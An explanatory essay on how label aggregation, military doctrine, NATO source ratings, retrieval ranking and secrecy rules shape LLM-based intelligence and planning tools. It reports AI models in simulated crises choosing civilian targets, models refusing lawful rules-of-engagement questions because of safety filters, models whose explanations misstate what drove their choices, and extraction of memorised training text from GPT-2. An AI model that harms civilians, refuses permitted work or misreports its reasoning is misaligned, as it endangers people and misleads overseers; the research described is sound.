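The simplest alternative to a senior reviewer is a majority vote. It works well when the annotators are about equally accurate and make mistakes independently, but it counts the best and worst annotators equally. If we know the probability *p* that each annotator is right, the best rule is to weight each vote by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same weighting that made a senior analyst worth about 1.6 juniors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) credits the rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

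Suppose five analysts look at a shed beside a road. Two seniors, each right 80 percent of the time, call it military. Three juniors, each right 70 percent of the time, call it civilian. They work independently, and half of all such sheds are military. The weights are

military: 2 × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 2.77

civilian: 3 × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 2.54.

The senior analysts' votes outweigh the others by 0.23 in log-odds, so the probability that the shed is military is 1/(1 + *e*^−0.23), or about 56 percent. A simple majority vote would have labeled it civilian. The better rule labels it "military" in the dataset, and the training software treats that label as 100 percent certain. Of every hundred sheds that split the analysts this way, about 44 would be civilian, but the model would learn to label them all military.

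The result also depends on the assumptions. If only one shed in ten in that district is military, the probability that this one is military, given the same five votes, is 12 percent. If the second senior repeated what the first had told him, his vote adds no evidence, and the probability that the shed is civilian is 76 percent. Someone who receives only the label can't redo either calculation.

Why the 100 percent matters is clearest from the quantity that training usually minimises. If the stored probability of "military" is *q* and the model's output is *m*, the penalty for that example is

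−*q* ln *m* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *m*),

which is smallest when *m* equals *q*. With *q* = 0.56 the model does best by answering 56 percent. With *q* = 1 it always gains by moving closer to certainty. A large dataset can soften this, because if some similar sheds have the label "military" and others "civilian", the model will learn something in between. That won't happen where one rule, such as "the senior's answer stands", resolves every similar dispute the same way.

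### Estimating who is reliable

In practice, a dataset's builders don't know in advance how accurate each annotator is. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate this from the votes alone. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of facial expressions, describes the steps. The method starts with a guess at the right answer for every item, for example the majority vote. Each annotator's error rate is then estimated from how often they depart from those guesses. The answers are guessed again, with more weight given to the annotators who departed less, and the last two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

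Dawid and Skene's method estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each category. An annotator who labels nearly everything military will rarely miss a launcher, so her "civilian" labels deserve a lot of weight and her "military" labels very little. The method helps most when annotators find some categories harder than others. In a simulation of this case with three labels per item, it recovered 88 percent of the true labels, compared with 79 percent for majority voting (*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, 2026).

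The model's weak point is its assumption that, for a given true answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplified version of reality. The simplification may be drastic in a military office, because analysts take the same courses and consult the same sources.

To see how it fails, imagine that three of five annotators identify buildings by consulting one old database, which is right 70 percent of the time. The other two study each image independently and are right 80 percent of the time. The three always agree, so the majority always matches the database. In the first round they therefore appear to make no mistakes at all. The two careful annotators agree with the database only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

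0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the time.

The method would therefore rate the three database readers as perfect and the two best annotators as little better than chance. The second round would give the same result, so the loop would stop with 30 percent of the labels wrong. Statisticians have begun to model such dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does so for LLMs that grade other models' answers. Such a method might detect that three annotators vote as a block. But if all five had used the database, the votes would contain no sign of the problem.

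Weighting annotators' labels by experience instead of estimated reliability also has problems. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to find and outline small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert. Six had worked on professional annotation projects, for 22 months on average. Working alone, these six did no better than the others. In some teams of three, an experienced member got two votes, which was enough to include an object without anyone else's support. The extra vote did not improve detection, and the teams' outlines included more ground outside the panels.

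The same experiment compared separate voting with a chain of reviewers, each correcting the previous reviewer's work. The teams that voted separately marked fewer false objects and drew more precise outlines. That fits the theory of cascades, although the study is small and a solar panel is much easier to identify than a missile under a tarpaulin. The experiment also doesn't contradict the findings on Canadian forecasters, whose senior members had far more than 22 months' practice.

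### Keeping the disagreement

A dataset can record disagreement among the people who label it. In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs of things like cats and lorries, and trained image models on the spread of answers. These models performed better on unfamiliar pictures than models trained on single labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered ones. In 2022 Aida Davani and colleagues used text that people had judged for hatefulness or emotion to train a model that predicted each annotator's answer separately. It did as well as or better than a model trained on the majority's answers, and its uncertainty tended to be higher where annotators disagreed.

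Both studies are civilian, and fifty opinions per picture would be expensive for most intelligence offices. Raw vote shares can also mislead. The five analysts' votes on the shed would give "military" 40 percent, but their track records justify 56 percent. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, which a model should not learn to imitate. Still, once people have voted, storing each vote with an anonymous code for the annotator takes little extra work, and it would let someone recalculate the label if two annotators turn out to have shared a source.

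### Outcomes that nobody checks

Labels based on facts would be better than labels based on opinions, and sometimes a patrol or a later photograph shows what was in a shed. But armed forces learn the truth mainly about the places they chose to strike or inspect. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases him.

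Suppose a region has 1,000 parked lorries, 200 of which carry launchers. An officer orders a closer look at the 100 he finds most suspicious, and 80 turn out to have launchers. The other 120 launchers are among the 900 lorries nobody checked. If the team building the next model labels every unchecked lorry as harmless, those 120 will be mislabelled in the training data. They will tend to be the kind of lorry this officer doesn't suspect, so the model will learn his blind spot along with his skill. Anyone who judges him by those labels will also conclude that he found every launcher, when he found only 40 percent of them.

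Leaving the unchecked lorries out of the dataset avoids the false labels, but it also leaves the model with no training data on them. The lack of inspections most disadvantages analysts who disagree with the officer. If a junior analyst thinks the officer has missed a launcher, no inspection will prove her right, although she may be proved right later if the launcher fires. Inspecting a random sample of the rejected cases would help. A drone sent to 60 of the other 900 lorries would find about eight launchers, enough to show that launchers were being missed.

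### Four ways doctrine gets into a language model

A label is the answer one person or a few people gave about one object, while doctrine is a whole institution's answer to a type of problem. Doctrine can enter an LLM-based system in four ways, which differ in how visible they are and how easy they are to change.

**Fine-tuning** continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of texts. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe one of the US Army's first attempts, a series of models called TRACLM. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents from the Army's publishing website and trained the first version on the plain text. For the third, they used another LLM to turn the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, which they mixed with 300,000 general ones.

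Later projects use much the same method. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model small enough for a laptop, trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Another model checked each record for several qualities, including doctrinal accuracy, and repaired or discarded those that failed. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used 8,119 public American defence documents, although its researchers are South Korean and its starting model, Qwen3, is Chinese. American doctrine spreads this way partly because the United States publishes so much of it.

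Park and colleagues also added ten years of defence news, but took it from official military and government sources. In a final stage, they trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question. The preferred answer stuck closely to a source document, while the other was fluent but deliberately flawed, for example incomplete or overgeneralised. This training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The method has no obvious place for a preferred answer that says a manual is wrong, although it doesn't teach the model to reject sound criticism of a manual, since the rejected answers were flawed.

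A model that has learned doctrine through training can't reliably cite where a statement came from, and updating it is slow. Ruiz and Sell collected their documents in March 2023 and April 2024, so if the Army replaced a manual in May 2024, a model trained on those documents would keep giving the old answer.

Retrieval is easier to update, and its answers can be traced to their sources. In EdgeRunner's product, a user can select a document, ask about it and follow a link from the answer to the passage behind it. But the search can still narrow what a user sees. If the library holds only manuals, or a planner phrases his question in their vocabulary, he will get passages from manuals.

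**System instructions** are standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an experimental planner, built at the Army Research Laboratory, that works this way. "COA" stands for "course of action", the military term for a candidate plan. The instructions told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that it was a commander's assistant and gave it some doctrine. The published version names only six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, with almost no guidance on when each is suitable. The model had to fill in the rest from its general training.

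**Planning templates** fix the form of a model's answer. COA-GPT's template required a plan to order every friendly unit either to attack towards a point or to engage a particular enemy unit. A plan that kept some tanks in reserve to see what the enemy did would have been hard to express. Changing the language model would not have helped, because the restriction came from the template.

The scoring had a similar effect. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which an American force had to cross a river and destroy the defenders. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each one that retreated back over a bridge. So although the instructions listed retrograde operations (organised withdrawals) among the defensive tasks, the scoring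 penalised withdrawing a unit across the river as heavily as losing it.

COA-GPT did well by this measure. It wrote plans in seconds, and after two rounds of human comments its best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. However, it lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI systems, probably because its units followed their first orders for the whole battle while the others could adjust. The scores are also limited evidence about war because the game's enemy mostly held fixed positions.

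Templates are likely to become more elaborate. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) criticizes earlier research for neglecting the step-by-step procedures of military planning and calls for software that follows them throughout the planning cycle.

### The case for doctrine

Despite these problems, a planning tool would be worse without doctrine. Staffs learn the law of war largely from manuals. Doctrine also gives units a common language and records what earlier forces learned, often through heavy losses, about matters such as fuel and river crossings.

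A model that doesn't know military language can itself lose information, and garbled abbreviations can make an analyst's warning useless. In a large Army experiment, Ruiz and Sell's organisation used a general-purpose LLM to summarise documents, and the model had trouble with Army jargon and descriptions of equipment.

Doctrine can even require variety. COA-GPT's template had the model explain why each plan was "distinguishable", meaning significantly different from the others. That standard comes from American planning practice, and a hurried staff might well skip it if the template did not require it.

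The alternatives may all belong to one way of thinking. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026), an essay by two officers who teach at Norway's staff college, distinguishes three Western and Soviet planning traditions. Anglo-American planners break an enemy down into capabilities and vulnerabilities to find his "centre of gravity", which is what his strength depends on. German planners rely more on a commander's judgement of where to concentrate as the battle develops. Soviet planners tried to put the enemy's entire system under pressure, in depth and over time. Chinese thinking, according to the essay, starts from different assumptions again.

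Sookermany and Slensvik argue that current AI best suits the centre-of-gravity approach because AI is good at mapping networks and finding patterns. Judgement in a changing situation is harder to put into a database. An AI tool would make the centre-of-gravity approach faster and more persuasive, while officers got less practice in other approaches. If the enemy organises its forces on different principles, the software may identify as decisive a point that hardly matters to the enemy.

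The essay's evidence comes from the classroom. Student teams that followed the standard procedure tended to settle quickly on similar analyses and plans. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem, for example by asking how the enemy's leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. The essay gives no numbers, and different conclusions aren't necessarily better. The students also showed this "checklist effect" with ordinary planning templates, so AI is not its cause.

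An LLM could in principle counteract this narrowing. Its general training text includes German and Soviet military writing, and it could plan the same operation in three traditions within minutes. The template therefore matters more than the model, because the model will fill in a box for the enemy's centre of gravity if the form has one.

### Tests with doctrinal answers

Doctrine gives developers a convenient answer key for testing whether a military model has learned anything. FitzGerald and colleagues based their correct answers on official doctrinal sources and had three Army officers vet most of the test sets. Their small model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in ten of twelve comparisons. Park and colleagues raised their model's score on multiple-choice questions about doctrine and defence news from 72 to 86 percent. In both cases, the training data and most of the test questions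 came from similar automated processes, though the researchers took steps to keep the test material out of training. The gains show that the models learned their source documents, but not that they would plan better.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the rules that limit force. The researchers drew on the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the department's ethics regulation. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families turned clauses from these texts into 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, and people checked that the source supported each answer. Several annotators independently answered a subset of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed.

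About 20 commercial and open models, tested without special prompting, scored from 81.1 percent (Mistral 7B) to 95.4 percent (Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o). Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on more clear-cut rules. Refusals were rare, and no model declined more than nine questions. Some refusals concerned lawful matters, such as when a unit may fire, apparently because words like "engage" had triggered a safety filter.

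One published multiple-choice question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The first option is that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful, and the last is that there are no restrictions. The correct answer, between them, is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. This is a fair statement of the law, but it leaves out whether 15 deaths are excessive for this target, which a commander would have to decide.

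A benchmark of this kind is good at finding gaps in a model's knowledge. If a model answers that civilians killed incidentally have no protection, an armed force should know before buying it, and the same test can show whether a new supplier's model is worse than the old one. The test can't show whether a model would detect that a rule fits a situation badly, because it marks answers against the rule itself. Removing disputed items makes the scores more reliable but also removes some cases where competent people read the doctrine differently. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score shows competence at structured judgements, not readiness for autonomous use.

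*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models' behavior rather than their knowledge. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as national leaders in 90 simulated crises. The benchmark counts how often they choose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, such as infrastructure that serves both soldiers and civilians. It also assigns each strike a notional number of civilian casualties. The crises were set in three regions, which let Drinkall check for regional bias, meaning that a model treats similar targets differently depending on where they are.

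All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Average notional casualties per strike rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

GPT-4o shared the top score on ARMOR 2025. It had evidently learned the rule against attacking civilians, but in Drinkall's simulations it sometimes broke that rule. The two tests differ in many ways, and the models were unmodified commercial ones, now old, with no lawyer reviewing their decisions. Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how adapted military systems would behave. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high score on doctrinal questions as evidence of lawful conduct.

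Neither benchmark measures narrowing directly. A model could pass both and still give a commander three versions of the same plan, or label the shed as military without showing that three of the five analysts disagreed.

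## How source ratings favour established intelligence

Someone has usually assessed a raw report before it reaches an analyst. NATO forces record that assessment as a letter for the source and a number for the information. British naval intelligence devised the system during the Second World War, and many people still call it the Admiralty Code.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
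|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's past record, and the number on how well the report fits with other information. Graders are supposed to judge the two separately, since a good source can be mistaken and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

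### Whether analysts keep the two scales apart

In practice, the letter and the number tend to match. During a US Army field exercise in the 1960s, fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of the graded reports, 87 percent had a matching pair such as A1 or C3, and 74 percent were rated B2. Some matching is natural because good sources send more true reports. But a grade shared by about three-quarters of graded reports gives the reader little help in choosing between them.

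In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them one rating, for either source reliability or information accuracy, and asked how likely each value of the other was. Ten captains treated the two ratings as unrelated, as the field manual required. The other 27 expected them to match. Afterwards, 24 of the 37 said they could not make the two judgements independently.

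The captains also estimated how likely a report with each grade was to be true. On average they gave 75 percent to an E1 report, confirmed information from an unreliable source, and 38 percent to an A5 report. One step down the credibility scale lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down the reliability scale. Each captain's figures were fairly stable when he repeated the exercise two weeks later, but the captains differed widely from one another. "Possibly true" meant about 40 percent to one and about 80 percent to another. A program that turns these grades into numerical weights has to use the same figure for everybody, and many of the people who assigned the grades will have meant a different one.

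The wording of the question also affects how analysts rate reports. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but the A5 report as more trustworthy.

### Why a new source starts low

Suppose a farmer who lives near the grain depot tells a patrol that the lorry is delivering irrigation pipe. Nobody has used him as a source before, so he gets an F. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces NATO's 2003 definitions, which NATO has since reissued with the same six levels. These definitions give a 5 to information that "positively contradicts previously reported information". The database already lists a launcher, so the farmer's report goes in as F5. If the database had listed pipe, the same report would have been rated 3 or better.

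This is often reasonable, because a report that contradicts a well-established fact is usually wrong. But the grade doesn't record how well established the earlier claim was, and in this case that claim was one analyst's uncertain reading of drone footage.

Samet's captains treated an F rating as negative rather than neutral, although it means only that a source's reliability is unknown. The 27 who linked the reliability and credibility scales thought that a report from an F source had about a 40 percent chance of a low credibility grade (4 or 5) and only a 20 percent chance of a high one (1 or 2).

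The farmer can improve his standing only if someone checks what he says. A simple estimate of a source's reliability, after *n* checked reports of which *r* were right, is

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose a new source starts with a rating of 50 percent, and three correct reports would raise it to 80. If a busy office follows up only sources rated above 70 percent, it will never check his first report, and he will stay at 50 percent however truthful he is. This is the same selective labels problem as with the lorries. We don't know how many real sources get stuck like this, because agencies don't publish their source records.

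### Circular reporting

A second report adds a lot if it is independent of the first, and almost nothing if it is a copy. Say the chance of a launcher at the depot is 10 percent before any reports arrive, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say also that a report of a launcher is four times as likely when there is one as when there isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four, so three of them give

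1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or 88 percent.

If the second and third reports were copied from the first, only one multiplication is justified:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or 31 percent.

A commander might well strike at 88 percent probability and send another drone at 31, yet the three reports can look the same whether they are independent or repeat a single claim. For example, one agency shares a claim with an ally, which rewrites it in its own format and sends it back. An official mentions the same claim to a journalist, and an analyst of public sources then cites the article. Each version may leave out where the claim came from, sometimes to protect the person who made it.

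NATO's definitions offer some protection against treating copies of a claim as confirmation. To give information a credibility rating of 1, the grader must be certain that it comes from a different source than the earlier reports. However, the 2003 definition of a 2 covered cases where nobody could guarantee that the sources were independent, provided that the "quantity and quality of previous reports" made the information likely enough. Enough copies of a claim could therefore help to get it rated "probably true".

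An analyst who searches intelligence files may find many reports that all come from one source. This was the case with Curveball, the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, where German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Americans. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, according to the 2005 presidential commission. The agency's collectors did not vet him, because they saw themselves as passing on Germany's material.

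Other people seemed to confirm his story, including a defector whom an Iraqi exile group had introduced to American intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency decided that the defector was a fabricator and issued a notice about him in May 2002, but it did not withdraw his report, which still supported the October estimate. So circular reporting, in which one source was counted many times, was only part of the problem.

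Curveball's case also shows that ratings do not always hold new sources back. He was new and unvetted, but his account fitted what the agencies already believed. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his germ lorries supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. Existing intelligence would count against the farmer's report, but it led analysts to explain away the evidence against Curveball's. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and the agency withdrew his reporting two months later.

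### How retrieval ranks documents

When a planner asks an LLM-based system about the depot, a search program first selects which stored passages to give the model. It typically converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's and passes on the top few.

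Some designers also want official documents to rank higher, often for good reasons, such as keeping a current manual above somebody's old slides. The simplest way is to give each document a relevance *R* and an authority *A*, both between 0 and 1, and to rank by

score = (1 − *w*)*R* + *wA*,

where *w* is the weight on authority. In the made-up example below, the model reads only the three highest-scoring documents.

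| Document | Relevance | Authority | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst's comment that the load may be pipe | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Public post by a farm supplier about a pipe delivery | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Target database entry for the depot | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Finished assessment of launchers in the district | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
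| Manual on how the enemy deploys launchers | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 0.1, the model receives the analyst's comment, the database entry and the supplier's post, and it can present two explanations to the planner. At 0.3, it receives the database entry, the assessment and the manual, all of which are about launchers. The supplier's post drops out once the weight passes about 0.14 and the analyst's comment once it passes about 0.27, and the planner won't know that either document exists.

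Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published how Maven's search ranks documents, so it may not use an authority weight. Even without one, copies of the same claim can push a dissenting document out of the results. If four documents repeat the database entry, they may fill the list on relevance alone. Giving the model five documents instead of three would include the dissent in this example, but the model would then have to choose between conflicting accounts.

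### How LLMs treat a source's name

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the source of a claim affects how much a model trusts it, using 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Each prompt showed two tables about an invented person, building or event, identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible. The researchers measured how far a model's answer shifted when they attributed each table to an invented source. Across 7,440 pairs of tables, the models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

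Repetition could reverse that order. When the prompt showed the same social media user's table twice, all the models came to favour the user over the government agency, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When the prompt instead attributed a single table to two different users, the shift was only about six points and the models still favoured the agency. They responded much more to repeated text than to the number of witnesses, the opposite of what guarding against circular reporting requires. A prompt telling them to weigh the sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough. Extra training combined with a similar prompt removed nearly four-fifths of the effect in one small model.

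These were forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, and none of the 13 models was a leading commercial one. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including three that were close to the frontier at the time: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model chose the best of ten computer-science papers for a research question. The researchers then swapped signs of prestige, such as the journal or conference, citation counts and authors' records, between high-status and low-status papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The choice changed in 39 percent of cases overall, and in 22 to 27 percent for the three stronger models.

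That headline figure measures sensitivity to prestige, which isn't quite the same as favouritism, since only 41 percent of the changed choices went to a paper with higher apparent status. Some of the changes may also be chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The originally prestigious papers provide better evidence of favouritism. They made up 30 percent of the candidates and won 52 percent of the choices with their real credentials, but only 33 percent after the swap. But when Jinadu and colleagues gave a middling paper inflated credentials, the models overall chose it barely more often than expected, and GPT-5.4 and Claude chose it slightly less often than expected.

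The models' explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. A strong instruction to ignore prestige cut the share of explanations mentioning it from 32 to 8 percent, but the share of choices that changed with the credentials fell only from 44 to 31 percent. A milder instruction made the three stronger models slightly more sensitive to prestige.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) found a similar pattern in peer review by an LLM. The model rated identical manuscripts lower on quality in every field when their authors came from less prestigious institutions.

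None of the three experiments tested intelligence material. The Army Research Laboratory sponsored Jinadu and colleagues' work, but the documents were computer-science papers, and none of the studies changed a classification marking or a rating, such as from B2 to F5. The effect probably extends to military documents, since Schuster and colleagues' models favoured government agencies over every other source type. How strong it would be for a current model reading real reports is still a guess.

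### The standing of open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence draws on publicly or commercially available information. It has high official status in the United States, where the intelligence community's open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 calls it the "INT of first resort" ("INT" is shorthand for a type of intelligence collection). According to Babel Street, a company that sells open-source intelligence software, an American citation standard requires a short note for each source on anything that affects its quality or credibility. The standard counts both tweets and databases as sources.

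The note improves on a letter rating because it can record that an account has posted from the same village for six years and that its photographs match satellite images. The NATO scale might give the same account only an F. But policy doesn't settle how much weight an analyst gives to a public post that contradicts an intercepted call, and people tend to trust information partly because it is secret.

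Public evidence has sometimes been very useful for identifying the kind of object in our example. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photographs and videos posted by bystanders to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. The official Dutch-led investigation announced the same conclusion in 2018.

There is also serious reason for caution, because an enemy can read the same networks and post on them. In February 2022, days before Russia's full invasion, Russian-backed separatists released a video of what they said was a sabotage attempt at a chemical site. Its metadata dated it to several days before the supposed attack. Open-source investigators caught this quickly, but the person who made the video had been careless.

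Fabrication has become much easier since then. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the American stock market in May 2023, and image generators have improved a great deal. One person can now invent a dozen eyewitnesses with different names and pictures, which makes it harder to judge whether reports are independent.

Coverage is also uneven. People post a lot from cities with good phone networks and little from poor or frightened villages, so a system that counts public reports will tend to find events in well-connected places. Ethiopia's Tigray region had almost no internet access for about two years during the war that began in 2020, so no one could tell from a lack of posts whether there was fighting in a Tigrayan town.

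Each of these reasons to check public information also applies to some secret sources. Curveball's false reports, for example, were always handled as secret intelligence. "Open source" also covers material of very different quality, so a search program that gives all of it the same low authority score would treat a commercial satellite image like an anonymous rumour.

### When a track record deserves weight

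A source's record should count when it consists of similar reports that someone has checked against evidence from elsewhere. A border guard who has been right about troop trains for ten years deserves to be believed about the next train, but his record is a much weaker reason to believe him about germ weapons.

Rating sources by the share of their reports that turned out right can put a useless informant above a useful one. In a district where 90 percent of parked lorries are harmless and the rest are launchers, an informant who calls every lorry harmless is right 90 percent of the time but provides no information. A second informant says "launcher" for 80 percent of the real launchers and 20 percent of the harmless lorries. She is right only 80 percent of the time, but when she reports a launcher, the odds that the lorry is one rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or four.

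To calculate that multiplier, an agency needs to know how often she reports a launcher when there isn't one and how many launchers she misses, so it has to check some of the lorries she called harmless. It also needs a stable code name for her, so that her reports stay together when different offices receive them, and a note of whether she saw the lorry herself or heard about it. The agency should store each outcome with the evidence for it, so that nobody treats a database entry based on her earlier report as confirmation of her next one. Every retelling needs a link to the original report so that the system counts that report only once.

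The best starting point for judging a new source like the farmer is the record of similar people. If patrols have checked 50 tips from local residents about vehicles and 35 were right, his tip should start with about a 70 percent chance of being right, with a wide margin of uncertainty. An agency that has no such figures should treat an F as a reason to check his story, especially when checking takes one drone flight and ignoring him could mean bombing a delivery of pipe.

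Even an excellent record may be part of a deception. Juan Pujol García, a double agent the British called Garbo, gained the trust of German intelligence by sending some true reports that arrived too late to be useful. In June 1944 he told the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a main attack elsewhere. They believed him and awarded him the Iron Cross. If they had credited only warnings that arrived in time to act on, his record would have looked much worse.

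## What security rules keep out of a system, and why

A planner may never see a report with the best possible grade, because he isn't allowed to read it. Officials mark plenty of information secret without a good reason, but many exclusions prevent an identifiable harm, such as the death of an informant. AI makes some of these harms more likely and creates a few new reasons to keep information out of a system.

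### The harms behind the rules

The best-known purpose of secrecy is to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques that supply intelligence. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the Soviet Union the names of Soviet officials who spied for the United States, and it executed at least ten of them.

A picture can reveal the capabilities of the satellite that took it. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch. Amateur satellite watchers used the shadows and viewing angle to work out which American satellite had taken it, and estimated that the satellite could show details about 10 centimetres across. An enemy who knows this can decide what to cover and when. A sharp satellite picture of a lorry may therefore have to stay out of a widely shared training set, even though anyone on the road can see the lorry. Blurring the picture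 hides how much detail the satellite can capture, but a model trained on blurred pictures will find it harder to tell whether a lorry is carrying pipe or a missile.

Need-to-know rules and compartments limit how much one person can leak. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems at an air base in Massachusetts, had a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group, although his job didn't require him to read them. The FBI arrested him in 2023. LLMs increase the risk, since a disloyal user could ask for a summary of the most damaging documents instead of searching for them one at a time.

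Under originator control, the agency that produced a report must agree before anyone passes it on or uses it in another document. The agency may know, for example, that only three people attended the meeting the report describes, so a quotation would expose the one who talked. A reader in another office can't judge that risk. Asking permission is manageable for one report, but a team that wants to train a model on 100,000 of them would need a blanket agreement, and without one it will probably leave out the controlled reports.

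Limits on sharing with allies protect information that an ally might leak or use for its own purposes, as well as information that allies have provided. In May 2017 Trump told Russian officials about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. Press reports said the intelligence had come from Israel, which had not agreed to the disclosure. An ally that expects such disclosures will share less, so a rule that keeps its reports out of one system may preserve the supply to others. But it also means that officers from two countries can plan an operation together from different maps.

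Privacy rules protect citizens from their own government. They followed scandals. In 1970, for example, Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that about a thousand plain-clothes Army investigators were watching civilian politics. American intelligence agencies may now collect and keep information about citizens and permanent residents only for authorised purposes, and their reports usually replace a citizen's name with a phrase such as "a US person". If the lorry's owner is an American who exports irrigation equipment, replacing his name could remove the best clue to its load. An official with a good reason can ask for the name, but he first has to suspect that it matters.

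### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria. The fitness company Strava had made the map by combining the runs of millions of customers. No single run was secret, but the soldiers' laps of the perimeter stood out in places where hardly anyone else wore a fitness tracker.

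Suppose an army stores missiles in one of 1,000 warehouses. A fuel contract, a guard roster and a road-repair notice each reveal one feature of the building, and each feature fits a tenth of the others. Any one of these documents leaves an enemy with about 100 candidates. If the features are independent, all three leave him with the right warehouse and, on average, one wrong one:

1 + 999 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 2.

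In the United States, Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that qualifies for classification. But somebody has to notice the combination first. Central Command's 179 Maven feeds can form 15,931 pairs and almost 940,000 groups of three. No office could review them all in advance, and an LLM that answers questions across the feeds can produce a combination that nobody has considered. An enemy who has collected the public pieces can use an LLM in the same way.

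This is a legitimate reason for caution, but it is easy to overuse, because almost any fact might help someone work out a secret when combined with others. The argument is much more convincing when an official can name the secret that the combined facts would reveal.

### Models trained on secrets

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training texts, and in doing so it memorises some passages. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. Later research found that larger models memorise more, and that passages are easier to extract if they were repeated in the training data or if the user already knows how they begin.

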